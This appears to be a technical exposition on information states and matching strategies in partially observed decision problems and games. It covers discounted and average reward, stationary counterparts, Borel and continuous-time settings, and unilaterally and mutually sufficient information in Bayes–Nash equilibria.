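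With such a summary, imitating a good strategy and finding one become different problems. Suppose every signal in the workshop is again correct with probability 0.8. The agent keeps a running count of "bad" signals minus "good" ones, but does not record whether it has repaired the machine. One optimal strategy on histories earns 1.292. Under it, the agent repairs after two "bad" signals. After one of each, it waits, then repairs if the third signal is "bad".

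At the second decision, a count of 1 can come from mixed signals followed by a "bad" one, with probability 0.16, or from two "bad" signals, a repair and then a "good" signal, with probability 0.272. The matching strategy therefore repairs at this count with probability $0.16/0.432$, about 0.37. Many of those repairs are unnecessary, and the strategy earns only 0.97.

A different strategy on the same count earns the full 1.292. It never repairs at the first decision, and at the second it repairs if the count is 3 or 1. Because no repair comes earlier, the count then determines the belief. As with the last signal alone, the agent has to plan its rules for the two decisions together:

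| Counts at which the agent repairs at the first decision | Best expected total |
|---|---|
| none | 1.292 |
| 2 and 0 | 1.26 |
| 0 only | 1.196 |
| 2 only | 1.02 |

(The remaining rules repair after two "good" signals, and none of them earns more than 1.04.)

Sinha and Mahajan describe a general method for such planning, the designer's approach. Imagine a designer who chooses all the rules in advance and observes nothing during the run. The designer can still calculate the joint distribution $\xi_t(s, k)$ of the hidden state and the agent state. Under rule $\rho_t$, the next joint distribution is

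$$\xi_{t+1}(s', k') = \sum_{s,\,k,\,u,\,y'} \xi_t(s, k)\, \rho_t(u \mid k)\, M(s' \mid s, u)\, O(y' \mid s')\, \mathbf{1}\{k' = \varphi(k, u, y')\},$$

and the expected reward at stage $t$ is $\sum_{s,k,u} \xi_t(s, k)\, \rho_t(u \mid k)\, R(s, u)$, where $R(s,u)$ is again the reward in hidden state $s$. So $\xi_t$ is an information state for the designer, whose "action" is the choice of a whole rule. Backward calculation on $\xi$ finds the best sequence of rules.

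This approach is computationally demanding because $\xi$ ranges over a continuum of distributions and the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of agent states. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) describes it as intractable for all but small toy problems.

If the rule may change from stage to stage, the best expected total does not require randomization. Sinha and Mahajan prove this from the convexity of the designer's value function. A more direct argument for a finite horizon is that, with everything else fixed, the expected total is linear in the action probabilities at one stage and one agent state, so some single action there is at least as good as any mixture.

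This argument fails if the agent must use the same rule at every stage, because changing one probability then affects all stages. In a three-state example with no observations and a discount factor of 0.9, Sinha and Mahajan show that the best fixed rule takes one of its two actions with probability about 0.39.

Fixed rules can also be much worse than rules that change over time. In another of their examples, the agent moves along a row of numbered cells but sees only which of two colours its cell has. The correct action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the wrong one gives −1 and sends it back to the start. The correct sequence of actions is known in advance, so an agent with a clock can follow it without looking at the cells. With a discount factor of 0.9, this agent earns a total discounted reward of 10, while the best deterministic fixed rule based on the colour earns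 about 4.

An agent's strategy can include choosing what to remember. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) considers several cooperating agents. Each agent draws its action and its next agent state together, with probabilities that depend on its current observation and previous agent state.

When the designer's approach takes too much computation, an agent can instead improve a fixed rule step by step. Under any fixed rule, the hidden state and the agent state together form a Markov chain, so the expected total can be found by solving a system of linear equations. Repeatedly adjusting the rule's probabilities to increase this total leads to a local optimum, though other rules may be better.

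Learning from experience raises a further difficulty. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state from observed rewards and transitions, and its standard convergence proof assumes a Markov state. Sinha and Mahajan report that it still converges on an agent state, under conditions on the learning rates and on the strategy used for exploration. The limit solves a planning problem whose rewards are

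$$r^K(k, u) = \sum_s \zeta(s \mid k, u)\, R(s, u),$$

where $\zeta$ gives the long-run probabilities of the hidden states under the exploration strategy. The transition probabilities are averages of the same kind. Two agents that explore differently can therefore learn different values for the same actions, even from unlimited data.

The learned $r^K$ and $P^K$ also make the agent state an approximate information state, so the bound of $2\alpha$ applies to the resulting strategy. This suggests choosing a summary that makes $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ small. Sinha and Mahajan trained a recurrent neural network to reduce these errors while it learned action values. The extra training objective significantly improved performance in the larger and more complicated grid-world tasks.

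## Does the match hold over infinite horizons and in continuous spaces?

The equivalence lemma does not weaken as the horizon $T$ grows, because its proof never uses $T$, unlike the error bounds for approximate information states. So $g$ and its matching strategy $\rho$ have the same expected reward at every stage over an infinite horizon, and the only new difficulty is how to combine these rewards.

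### Discounted and average reward

With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the expected discounted total is

$$J_\gamma(g) = \mathbb{E}^g\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} r_t(X_t, U_t)\Big].$$

If no reward exceeds $\bar r$ in absolute value, the stages after stage $n$ contribute at most $\gamma^n \bar r/(1-\gamma)$. The first $n$ stages contribute the same amount under both strategies, and the bound on the rest goes to zero as $n$ grows, so $J_\gamma(g) = J_\gamma(\rho)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\bar r = 1$, the stages after stage 100 contribute less than 0.0003.

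Without discounting, or with unbounded rewards, the total reward may have no expected value. *Sufficiency of Markov Policies for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes* calls an expected total "defined" if the positive terms or the negative terms have a finite expected sum. Matching preserves both expected sums, because the positive and negative parts of $r^K$ are also functions of the information state and the action. So if the expected total is defined for $g$, it is defined for $\rho$ and has the same value.

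This example shows what can go wrong otherwise. An agent sees a fair coin toss before each decision, and $K$ is constant. At stage $t$ the agent can collect $2^{t-1}$, pay $2^{t-1}$ or do nothing. Under $g$, it collects as long as every toss has come up heads, pays at the first tails and does nothing from then on. The expected reward is 0 at every stage, but the total is −1 with probability 1, because the payment is 1 more than everything collected before it. Under $\rho$, the agent collects with probability $2^{-t}$ and pays with probability $2^{-t}$ at stage $t$, independently of the other stages. Its total is finite with probability 1 but has no expected value, because the positive and negative parts of the total both have infinite means.

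Long-run average reward needs less care. It is

$$\liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}^g[r_t(X_t, U_t)],$$

where the lower limit, $\liminf$, is the smallest value that the averages keep returning to. For each $n$, the average is the same number under $g$ and $\rho$, so the lower limits agree even if the averages never converge. It is enough for each stage to have a finite expected reward. Kara and Yüksel work with costs and use the upper limit, which agrees for the same reason.

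The match preserves the long-run average reward only if the expectation is taken before the limit. Suppose the stages are divided into blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the reward equals the action, 0 or 1. An agent tosses a coin once. After heads it takes action 1 in the odd-numbered blocks and 0 in the even-numbered ones, and after tails it does the reverse. In every run, the average reward so far keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, so its lower limit is 1/3. If $K$ is constant, the matching strategy $\rho$ tosses a fresh coin at every stage, and its average reward converges to 1/2. Both strategies have an expected reward of 1/2 at every stage, but someone who cares about the lower limit within a single run would prefer $\rho$.

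### A matching strategy without the stage number

As the clock example showed, $\rho$ may have to change from stage to stage even if $g$ does not. When $P^K$ and $r^K$ are the same at every stage, there is a stationary alternative, meaning one that uses only $K$. Let $N^g(k,u)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $u$ at information state $k$:

$$N^g(k,u) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{P}^g(K_t = k, U_t = u), \qquad N^g(k) = \sum_u N^g(k,u).$$

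The stationary matching strategy is

$$\bar\rho(u \mid k) = \frac{N^g(k,u)}{N^g(k)} \qquad \text{whenever } N^g(k) > 0.$$

It is an average of the probabilities $\rho_t(u \mid k)$ over the stages, with weights $\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{P}^g(K_t = k)$.

To prove that $\bar\rho$ reproduces the discounted visits, start with the flow equation. A visit to $k'$ either happens at the first stage or follows a visit to some $k$ one stage earlier, so

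$$N^g(k') = \nu^K(k') + \gamma \sum_{k,\,u} N^g(k,u)\, P^K(k' \mid k,u).$$

By the definition of $\bar\rho$, we can replace $N^g(k,u)$ with $N^g(k)\,\bar\rho(u \mid k)$:

$$N^g(k') = \nu^K(k') + \gamma \sum_{k} N^g(k) \sum_u \bar\rho(u \mid k)\, P^K(k' \mid k,u).$$

The visits under $\bar\rho$ satisfy this equation too. Let $e(k) = N^g(k) - N^{\bar\rho}(k)$. Subtracting the two equations gives

$$e(k') = \gamma \sum_k e(k) \sum_u \bar\rho(u \mid k)\, P^K(k' \mid k,u), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sum_{k'} |e(k')| \le \gamma \sum_k |e(k)|.$$

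The sum of $|e(k)|$ is finite, because the discounted visits under each strategy total $1/(1-\gamma)$. Since $\gamma < 1$, the sum must be 0. So $N^g(k) = N^{\bar\rho}(k)$, and multiplying by $\bar\rho(u \mid k)$ gives $N^g(k,u) = N^{\bar\rho}(k,u)$. The expected discounted total is $\sum_{k,u} N(k,u)\, r^K(k,u)$, so it is the same under both strategies.

*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* proves a more general theorem for systems whose state the agent sees. In that paper, a Markovian strategy must also ignore the stage number. The theorem covers finite and infinite spaces, any strategy and any discount factor up to and including 1. It assumes only that the state space splits into countably many pieces, each with a finite expected discounted number of visits, which is always true when $\gamma < 1$. The theorem also applies to $K$, because the summaries and actions alone form a fully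 observed system.

In the paper's one-state example, described earlier, the original strategy takes the action "continue" $n$ times and then "stop". Its stationary counterpart stops at each stage with probability

$$\frac{\gamma^n}{1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^n},$$

so the length of its runs has a geometric distribution. For $n = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$:

| | Original strategy | Stationary counterpart |
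|---|---|---|
| Discounted number of "continue" actions | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Discounted number of "stop" actions | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Probability of stopping at the first stage | 0 | 0.30 |
| Length of a run | always 3 | random, with mean 3.35 |

The counterpart $\bar\rho$ depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it stops with probability 1/7, and its runs last seven stages on average. So $\bar\rho$ preserves totals for only one discount factor, while $\rho$ preserves them for all. A workshop that discounts its earnings at one rate and has a limit on its repairs, discounted at another rate, therefore needs $\rho$, which depends on the stage number.

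Anyone who estimates $\bar\rho$ from records of past runs must also account for discounting, by giving a visit at stage $t$ weight $\gamma^{t-1}$. In the example, plain counts would give a stopping probability of 1/3, which would lower the discounted number of "continue" actions from 1.9 to about 1.67. The records may come from several strategies, such as those of different doctors. Picking one of these strategies at random at the start of each run is a single strategy, so one stationary strategy can reproduce the visits in the pooled records.

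Without discounting, a stationary counterpart may not exist. In another example from the paper, an agent stops at the first stage with probability 1/2 and otherwise continues forever, so its expected number of stops is 1/2. A stationary strategy either eventually stops with probability 1 or never stops, so its expected number of stops is 1 or 0. The theorem's assumption fails here because the expected number of visits to the only state is infinite. A strategy that can depend on the stage number can match the original by stopping with probability 1/2 at stage 1 and continuing at every later stage.

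Average reward has the same problem, which is partly why Derman and Strauch let their rules depend on time. Suppose the agent alternates between actions 1 and 0 in blocks of doubling length, without the initial coin toss. The lower limit of its average reward is 1/3 whether the reward is $u$ or $1-u$. A stationary strategy that takes action 1 with probability $p$ has average rewards of $p$ and $1-p$ in these two cases, which cannot both be 1/3.

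### Conditional distributions in place of averages

With continuous observations, every single value of $K$ may have probability zero, and the matching rule then gives 0/0 everywhere. The remedy is to define $\rho$ through sets of values. For every measurable set $C$ of information states and $B$ of actions, $\rho$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}^g(K_t \in C, U_t \in B) = \int_C \rho_t(B \mid k)\; \mathbb{P}^g(K_t \in dk).$$

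A $\rho_t$ with this property is called a regular conditional distribution of the action given the information state.

For example, an agent wants to guess a quantity that is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. It has two readings with independent normal errors of variance 1, and it pays the squared error of its guess. The sum of the readings determines the belief, so let $K$ be that sum. Suppose $g$ guesses the first reading and ignores the second, which costs 1 on average. Given $K = k$, the first reading is normal with mean $k/2$ and variance 1/2, so $\rho$ draws its guess from that distribution. The quantity itself then has mean $k/3$ and variance 1/3, and the expected cost of the guess is

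$$\frac13 + \frac12 + \Big(\frac k2 - \frac k3\Big)^2 = \frac56 + \frac{k^2}{36}.$$

The mean of $K^2$ is 6, so $\rho$ also costs $\tfrac56 + \tfrac16 = 1$ on average.

The general result needs the following:

- The full states, information states and actions lie in standard Borel spaces. These include finite and countable sets, Euclidean spaces and most other spaces that arise in practice.
- $\Psi_t$ and the rewards are measurable functions.
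- $P_t$, $P^K_t$ and $g_t$ are measurable kernels, which means that the probability they give to any fixed measurable set is a measurable function of the state, or of the state and action.

For a single set $B$, the Radon–Nikodym theorem gives a function $\rho_t(B \mid k)$ that is unique except on a set of $k$ with probability zero. But there may be uncountably many sets $B$, and their exceptional sets could together cover every $k$. In standard Borel spaces, a theorem in Bertsekas and Shreve's book gives one measurable choice of $\rho_t$ that is a probability distribution over actions for every $k$. *Sufficiency of Markov Policies for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes* uses this theorem to construct its matching strategy. If some actions are unavailable in some states, the paper also assumes that a measurable rule for picking an available action exists, and uses that rule wherever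 $\rho_t$ would otherwise give unavailable actions positive probability.

The proof of the lemma then goes through with integrals in place of sums. The induction step becomes

$$\mathbb{P}^g(K_{t+1} \in C) = \iint P^K_t(C \mid k,u)\, \rho_t(du \mid k)\; \mathbb{P}^g(K_t \in dk),$$

and the right-hand side is the same for $\rho$ if $K_t$ has the same distribution under both strategies. Nothing in this argument requires continuity.

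### Beliefs in Borel spaces

To apply the lemma to beliefs, we also need the belief to be an information state in such spaces. The finite belief update divides by the probability of the signal, which is zero for most continuous signals. The general construction starts instead from the joint distribution of the next hidden state and the next signal. Given belief $b$ and action $u$, the probability that they lie in sets $B$ and $C$ is

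$$R(B \times C \mid b,u) = \int \int_B O(C \mid s')\, M(ds' \mid s,u)\, b(ds).$$

Let $R'(C \mid b,u)$ be the probability of the signal alone. The same kind of theorem as before splits the joint distribution into the signal and a conditional distribution of the hidden state:

$$R(B \times C \mid b,u) = \int_C \varphi(b,u,y)(B)\; R'(dy \mid b,u).$$

Here $\varphi(b,u,y)$ is the new belief. It is measurable in $b$, $u$ and $y$ together, so the induced kernel

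$$P^K(D \mid b,u) = \int \mathbf{1}\{\varphi(b,u,y) \in D\}\; R'(dy \mid b,u)$$

is measurable too. As in the finite case, the choice of $\varphi$ on a set of signals with probability zero does not affect $P^K$. The set of beliefs is itself a Borel space, so the matching rule applies to it directly.

Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky (2018), in *Partially Observable Total-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities*, cite Hinderer for this reduction in countable state spaces, and Rhenius, Yushkevich (also spelled Yuškevič), and Bertsekas and Shreve, among others, for Borel spaces. *Convergence of Probability Measures and Markov Decision Models with Incomplete Information* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky, 2014) reports that Hinderer, Rhenius and Yushkevich divided the state into coordinates that the agent sees and coordinates that it does not. Bertsekas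 and Shreve instead used a separate observation kernel, as in the formulas above.

### Matching does not guarantee an optimum

Matching starts from a given strategy, so it does not require a best strategy to exist, and in continuous spaces there may be none. Suppose the workshop's machine is good or bad with probability 1/2 each, and the workshop can inspect it once before deciding on a repair. The workshop chooses an inspection intensity $a$ between 0 and 1 and pays $a$. A good machine always gives a reading of 0, and a bad one gives a reading uniformly distributed between 0 and $a$. A repair again earns 3 if the machine is bad and loses 1 if it is good.

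Any positive intensity reveals the machine's condition with probability 1, so the workshop earns $1.5 - a$. With $a = 0$ the reading reveals nothing, and the workshop can earn at most 1 on average, by repairing the machine. The workshop can therefore get as close to 1.5 as it likes but never reach it. A strategy with $a = 0.01$ earns 1.49, and so does its matching strategy on beliefs.

The difficulty arises because information disappears suddenly at $a = 0$, even though the readings of a bad machine approach 0 smoothly. Feinberg and colleagues credit Huizhen Janey Yu with an example of this kind. They prove that an optimal strategy exists under three conditions, which they state for costs:

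- **Costs.** The cost is bounded below if there is discounting, and nonnegative if there is not. When states and actions converge, the cost at the limit is no higher than the limit of the costs. Also, if a sequence of states converges and the costs stay bounded, some subsequence of the actions converges.
- **Transitions.** $M$ is weakly continuous, which means that the expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next hidden state changes continuously with the current hidden state and action.
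- **Signals.** $O$ is continuous in total variation, which means that small changes in the hidden state or action change the probabilities of all sets of signals by a uniformly small amount.

Under these conditions, some deterministic stationary strategy on beliefs is optimal over an infinite horizon, and the optimal finite-horizon values converge to the infinite-horizon value as the horizon grows. The inspection example fails the condition on signals because a bad machine gives a reading of exactly 0 with probability 1 when $a = 0$, but with probability 0 for every positive $a$. A signal satisfies the condition if it is a continuous function of the hidden state and action plus noise with a continuous density.

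These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Kara and Yüksel give an alternative to the last two, in which $M$ is continuous in total variation and the signal does not depend on the action. Under this alternative, the signal need not vary continuously with the hidden state. The inspection example does not satisfy it either, because the intensity affects the reading.

### Continuous time

In a jump process, the state jumps at random times instead of at fixed stages and stays the same between jumps. The jump rate depends on the current state and action. *Sufficiency of Markov Policies for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes* studies such processes when the agent sees the state. The original strategy $g$ may use all past jumps and their times. The matching rule is the same as before, with the current state as $K_t$ and the time as $t$.

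An agent cannot simply make a fresh random draw at every instant, because the resulting process of actions may not be measurable. Randomizing instead means averaging the jump rates. If $q(k' \mid k,u)$ is the rate of jumps from $k$ to $k'$ under action $u$, the rate under $\rho$ is

$$q^\rho_t(k' \mid k) = \sum_u \rho_t(u \mid k)\, q(k' \mid k,u).$$

Since continuous time has no next stage, induction does not work. The proof uses Kolmogorov's forward equation, which balances the probability flowing into a state against the probability flowing out. For countably many states, with $p_t(k) = \mathbb{P}(K_t = k)$, it is

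$$\frac{d}{dt}\, p_t(k') = \sum_{k \ne k'} p_t(k)\, q^\rho_t(k' \mid k) \;-\; p_t(k') \sum_{k \ne k'} q^\rho_t(k \mid k').$$

The state probabilities under $\rho$ satisfy this equation, and so do those under $g$, because the average jump rate under $g$ given the current state is $q^\rho_t$. If the equation has only one solution for the given initial distribution, the two sets of probabilities are equal.

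There can be several solutions if the process can explode, that is, make infinitely many jumps in a finite time. For example, suppose a process jumps from state $n$ to state $n+1$ at rate $2^n$. Starting from state 0, it passes through all the states in an expected time of $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$. It then moves to an extra state, where it stays and incurs no further costs. Bounded jump rates rule out explosions. So do bounded arrival rates in a queue, even if service rates are unbounded, because customers cannot keep leaving faster than they arrive.

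When $\rho$ can lead to an explosion, the paper proves only an inequality. The probabilities under $\rho$ are the smallest solution of the forward equation, so for every ordinary state $k$ and action $u$,

$$\mathbb{P}^\rho(K_t = k, U_t = u) \le \mathbb{P}^g(K_t = k, U_t = u).$$

With nonnegative costs, the cost under $\rho$ is therefore no higher than under $g$, but with nonnegative rewards, the reward is no higher either. If the probability of explosion under $\rho$ before some time is zero, the probabilities are equal up to that time. The paper leaves open whether equality always holds.

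The expected costs can differ even without explosions if a jump's cost depends on the action. In an example from the paper, one action makes the process leave a state at rate 2 and costs 1 per jump, while another makes it leave at rate 1 and costs 2 per jump. Either action costs 2 per unit of time in the state, as does a strategy that alternates between them on successive visits. Suppose that at some moment $\rho$ gives each action probability 1/2. The average jump rate and the average cost per jump are then both 1.5, so the paper's model assigns $\rho$ a cost rate of 2.25. This is higher than 2 because the model averages the rate and the cost separately, without accounting for the faster action causing two thirds of the jumps. Charging each jump at the cost of the action that caused it would give a cost rate of 2.

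## Does the match hold when there are other players?

Suppose Alice and Bob act on the same system, but each sees and remembers different things. If Bob keeps his strategy fixed, he is part of Alice's environment, and she faces a Markov decision process whose state is her own history. The kernel and rewards depend on Bob's strategy, so a summary of her history that works against one strategy may fail against another. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this view of a game is exact while the other players' strategies stay fixed and fails when they change, for instance because everyone is learning at once.

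### One player's decision problem

Let $H^i_t$ be the history of player $i$, and let $K^i_t = \Psi^i_t(H^i_t)$ be a summary that the player can update from new information. Write $g^i$ for player $i$'s strategy, $g^{-i}$ for the strategies of all the others, and $J^i(g)$ for player $i$'s expected total reward. Tang and colleagues call $K^i$ an information state under $g^{-i}$ if, for every strategy $g^i$,

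$$\mathbb{P}^{g^i, g^{-i}}(K^i_{t+1} = k' \mid h^i_t, u^i_t) = P^{i,\,g^{-i}}_t(k' \mid k^i_t, u^i_t), \qquad \mathbb{E}^{g^i, g^{-i}}[R^i_t \mid h^i_t, u^i_t] = r^{i,\,g^{-i}}_t(k^i_t, u^i_t).$$

These are the transition and reward conditions for a single agent, except that the kernel and reward may depend on $g^{-i}$, so the equivalence lemma applies. Player $i$ can switch to a matching strategy on $K^i$ and earn the same expected total reward, as long as nobody else changes strategy.

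In games, the usual question is which strategies form an equilibrium. A list of strategies $g$, one per player, is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy alone:

$$J^i(g) \ge J^i(\tilde g^i, g^{-i}) \qquad \text{for every player } i \text{ and strategy } \tilde g^i.$$

To preserve an equilibrium and its payoffs, a replacement strategy for player $i$ must also leave the other players' rewards unchanged and give them no new reason to deviate. The lemma guarantees neither. For example, suppose Bob sees a fair bit and then chooses 0 or 1. Alice earns 1 if his choice equals the bit and 0 otherwise. Bob's reward is always 0, so a constant summary is an information state for him. If he copies the bit, Alice earns 1, but under his matching strategy, which can't depend on the bit, she earns only 1/2 on average.

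### A threat that needs memory

Even a replacement that preserves everyone's payoffs can destroy an equilibrium, as a two-stage game from Tang and colleagues shows. At stage 1, Alice chooses 0 or 1. She earns that amount and Bob loses it. Bob sees her choice, and at stage 2 he chooses −1 or 1. Alice earns the number he chooses, while he earns 0 either way. Two of the equilibria, with Alice's payoff written first, are:

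- **(2, −1).** Alice plays 1, and Bob plays 1 whatever she did.
- **(1, 0).** Alice plays 0. Bob plays 1 if she played 0, and −1 if she played 1. Switching to 1 would give Alice $1 - 1 = 0$, so she does not switch. Bob is willing to carry out the threat because it costs him nothing.

If Bob forgets Alice's move, he plays 1 with the same probability $p$ after either move, so Alice always earns 1 more by playing 1. She therefore plays 1 in every equilibrium of this kind, and the payoffs are $(2p, -1)$. This means $(2, -1)$ is still an equilibrium payoff, but $(1, 0)$ no longer is.

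Bob's constant summary is an information state whatever Alice does, and it is also sufficient for predicting her reward from his action. Matching therefore works as long as Alice keeps playing 0. Bob's threatening strategy then always plays 1, so the matching strategy always plays 1, and the payoffs are still (1, 0). But if Alice switches to 1, she earns 2 against the matching strategy instead of the 0 she would earn against the original.

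The match depends on Alice's strategy, because the matching rule weights the moves that Bob forgets by their probabilities, which her strategy sets. If Alice always played 1, Bob's threatening strategy would match "always play −1" instead. No strategy without memory matches the threatening strategy in both cases.

### Unilaterally sufficient information

Tang and colleagues rule out this problem with a stronger condition. They call $K^i$ unilaterally sufficient information for player $i$ if there are functions $F$ and $\Phi$ such that, for all strategies $g$ of all players,

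$$\mathbb{P}^g(s_t, h_t \mid k^i_t) = F^{i,\,g^i}_t(h^i_t \mid k^i_t)\;\, \Phi^{i,\,g^{-i}}_t(s_t, h^{-i}_t \mid k^i_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the hidden state, $h_t$ lists every player's history, and $h^{-i}_t$ lists the histories of everyone except player $i$.

The factor $F$ is the probability of player $i$'s full history given its summary, and it supplies the weights for the matching rule. It may depend on $g^i$ but not on $g^{-i}$, so the other players cannot change the weights. In statistical terms, $K^i$ is a sufficient statistic when player $i$'s history is the data and the others' strategies are the unknown parameter. Bob's constant summary is not sufficient, because the probability that Alice played 1 is part of her strategy.

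The factor $\Phi$ concerns prediction. Dividing both sides by $F$ gives

$$\mathbb{P}^g(s_t, h^{-i}_t \mid h^i_t) = \Phi^{i,\,g^{-i}}_t(s_t, h^{-i}_t \mid k^i_t),$$

so the summary predicts the hidden state and the other players' histories as well as the full history does. The product form means that, given $K^i$, the details that player $i$ drops are independent of the hidden state and of everything the other players have seen.

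It follows that a player cannot drop anything that another player has also seen, unless the summary already determines it. To be dropped, such a detail would have to be independent of itself given $K^i$, which is possible only if $K^i$ determines it. This applies even to details that don't affect payoffs. For example, suppose Alice and Bob see the same fair coin toss, then each choose one of two cafés. If they meet at the north café, she earns 2 and he earns 1. If they meet at the south café, she earns 1 and he earns 2. If they miss each other, both earn 0. Going north after heads and south after tails is an equilibrium worth 1.5 to each. If both ignore the toss, the only equilibrium payoffs are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2/3, 2/3). If only Alice saw the toss, she could safely forget it, because Bob could not distinguish a choice based on the toss from one based on a fresh random draw.

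A player can also drop private information that did matter once. Suppose several firms each have a production cost that only the firm itself sees. Everyone sees all the firms' actions and a noisy public signal about each cost. The costs start out independent, and given the actions they change independently of one another. Tang and colleagues prove that the public record together with a firm's current cost is unilaterally sufficient, so the firm can forget its earlier costs. The main step is to show that the costs stay independent given the public record. If $c^i_{1:t}$ is the path of firm $i$'s cost and $h^0_t$ the public record, then

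$$\mathbb{P}^g(c^1_{1:t}, \dots, c^n_{1:t} \mid h^0_t) = \prod_{i=1}^n \xi^{g^i}_t(c^i_{1:t} \mid h^0_t).$$

A firm's old costs therefore contain no information about its rivals beyond what is in the public record, and the distribution of those costs, given the firm's current cost and that record, depends only on the firm's own strategy.

### Replacing one strategy at a time

If every player's summary is unilaterally sufficient, then strategies on the summaries attain the same Bayes–Nash equilibrium payoffs as strategies on full histories. One direction follows directly from the definition of equilibrium. Tang and colleagues count a list of summary strategies as an equilibrium only if no player can gain by deviating to any strategy, including those that use the full history, so every equilibrium on the summaries is an ordinary equilibrium.

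For the other half, start from any equilibrium $g$ and replace one player's strategy at a time.

1. **The summary predicts everyone's rewards.** Given player $i$'s history, the hidden state and the other players' actions have probability

   $$\mathbb{P}^g(s_t, u^{-i}_t \mid h^i_t) = \sum_{h^{-i}_t} \Big(\prod_{j \ne i} g^j_t(u^j_t \mid h^j_t)\Big)\, \Phi^{i,\,g^{-i}}_t(s_t, h^{-i}_t \mid k^i_t).$$

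The right-hand side depends on player $i$'s history only through $k^i_t$. The hidden state, the actions and fresh noise determine all rewards and all new information. So $K^i$ is an information state under every $g^{-i}$, and it remains one if we replace player $i$'s reward with any other player's.

2. **The replacement preserves everyone's payoffs.** Define

   $$\rho^i_t(u \mid k) = \sum_{h} g^i_t(u \mid h)\, F^{i,\,g^i}_t(h \mid k).$$

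   This is the matching rule, and $g^{-i}$ does not appear in it. Applying the equivalence lemma to each player's reward in turn gives

   $$J^j(g^i, g^{-i}) = J^j(\rho^i, g^{-i}) \qquad \text{for every player } j \text{ and every } g^{-i}.$$

3. **Nobody gains a new reason to deviate.** Player $i$ earns the same with $\rho^i$ as with $g^i$, which was a best reply, so $\rho^i$ is a best reply too. Now suppose another player $j$ considers deviating. By step 2, the deviation earns $j$ the same against $\rho^i$ as against $g^i$. Against $g^i$ it earns at most $J^j(g)$, because $g$ is an equilibrium. Without deviating, $j$ still earns $J^j(g)$ after player $i$ switches to $\rho^i$, again by step 2, so the deviation does not pay. This argument needs the same $\rho^i$ to match $g^i$ both before and after player $j$ deviates.

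4. **Repeat.** The new list of strategies is an equilibrium with the same payoffs. The next player's summary is unilaterally sufficient whatever the others do, so the same steps apply until every player uses only a summary.

### Mutually sufficient information

A weaker condition asks only that the players' summaries fit together. The summaries $K = (K^i)$ are mutually sufficient information if, for every player $i$ and all strategies $\rho^{-i}$ that the others could base on their own summaries, $K^i$ is an information state under $\rho^{-i}$. In other words, each player can afford to forget as long as everyone else forgets too. Tang and colleagues show that it is enough to have

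$$\mathbb{P}^{g^i,\,\rho^{-i}}(s_t, k^{-i}_t \mid h^i_t) = \Phi^{i,\,\rho^{-i}}_t(s_t, k^{-i}_t \mid k^i_t)$$

for every $g^i$. Compared with the prediction formula for unilateral sufficiency, player $i$ has to predict only the others' summaries $k^{-i}_t$, not their full histories, and only when the others act on those summaries. No condition restricts the weights $F$. If each player's summary is unilaterally sufficient, the summaries are also mutually sufficient, but the converse is false. In the game with the threat, Bob's constant summary and Alice's full history are mutually sufficient.

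Mutual sufficiency guarantees at least one equilibrium in summary strategies. When the other players use their summaries, $K^i$ is an information state, so some strategy on $K^i$ is a best reply among all strategies available to player $i$. Since this holds for every player, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem gives a list of summary strategies that are best replies to one another. Tang and colleagues first require every action to have probability at least $\epsilon$, because conditional probabilities can jump when an action's probability reaches zero. They then let $\epsilon$ shrink to zero.

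This argument yields an equilibrium but does not reproduce a given one. If the other players' equilibrium strategies depend on details outside their summaries, $K^i$ may not be an information state against them. Even if it is, the matching strategy may still give other players a reason to deviate, as Bob's does.

Two well-known kinds of equilibrium rely on mutual sufficiency. One is the Markov perfect equilibrium of Maskin and Tirole, in which all players see the state and one another's past actions but act only on the current state. If the other players do this, player $i$ needs only the current state to predict their actions. The current state is generally not unilaterally sufficient, because it omits past states and actions that everyone saw. Restricting players to the current state can therefore remove equilibria in which they punish past actions. In a repeated game with no state, even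 a constant summary for every player is mutually sufficient.

The other kind, due to Nayyar and colleagues, uses common-information beliefs. Each player's information consists of a public part $H^0_t$ and a private part $L^i_t$. The common-information belief is the distribution of the hidden state and everyone's private information given the public part:

$$\Pi_t(s, l) = \mathbb{P}(S_t = s, L_t = l \mid H^0_t).$$

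If this belief does not depend on the players' strategies, the summaries $K^i_t = (\Pi_t, L^i_t)$ are mutually sufficient. Player $i$ can work out what the others probably know by conditioning the public belief on its own private information:

$$\mathbb{P}(s, l^{-i} \mid h^i_t) = \frac{\Pi_t(s, l^i, l^{-i})}{\sum_{\tilde s,\, \tilde l^{-i}} \Pi_t(\tilde s, l^i, \tilde l^{-i})}.$$

Over an infinite horizon, these beliefs can take a continuum of values, and the private information may grow without limit. In *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, Sang and Maheshwari (2026) keep only the last $\ell$ pieces of public and private information. They also assume that the common-information belief does not depend on the strategies, and they add conditions under which old information loses its influence. Any Nash equilibrium of the resulting finite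 game is an approximate equilibrium of the original one, and the most a player could gain by deviating goes to zero as $\ell$ grows.

### Forgetting and randomization

Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium on the summaries in mixed strategies, where each player picks one deterministic summary strategy at random before play begins. This doesn't establish an equilibrium in behavioural strategies, which randomize at each stage. Kuhn's theorem would convert each player's mixed strategy into an equivalent behavioural one, but it requires full memory, and the summaries may omit part of the history.

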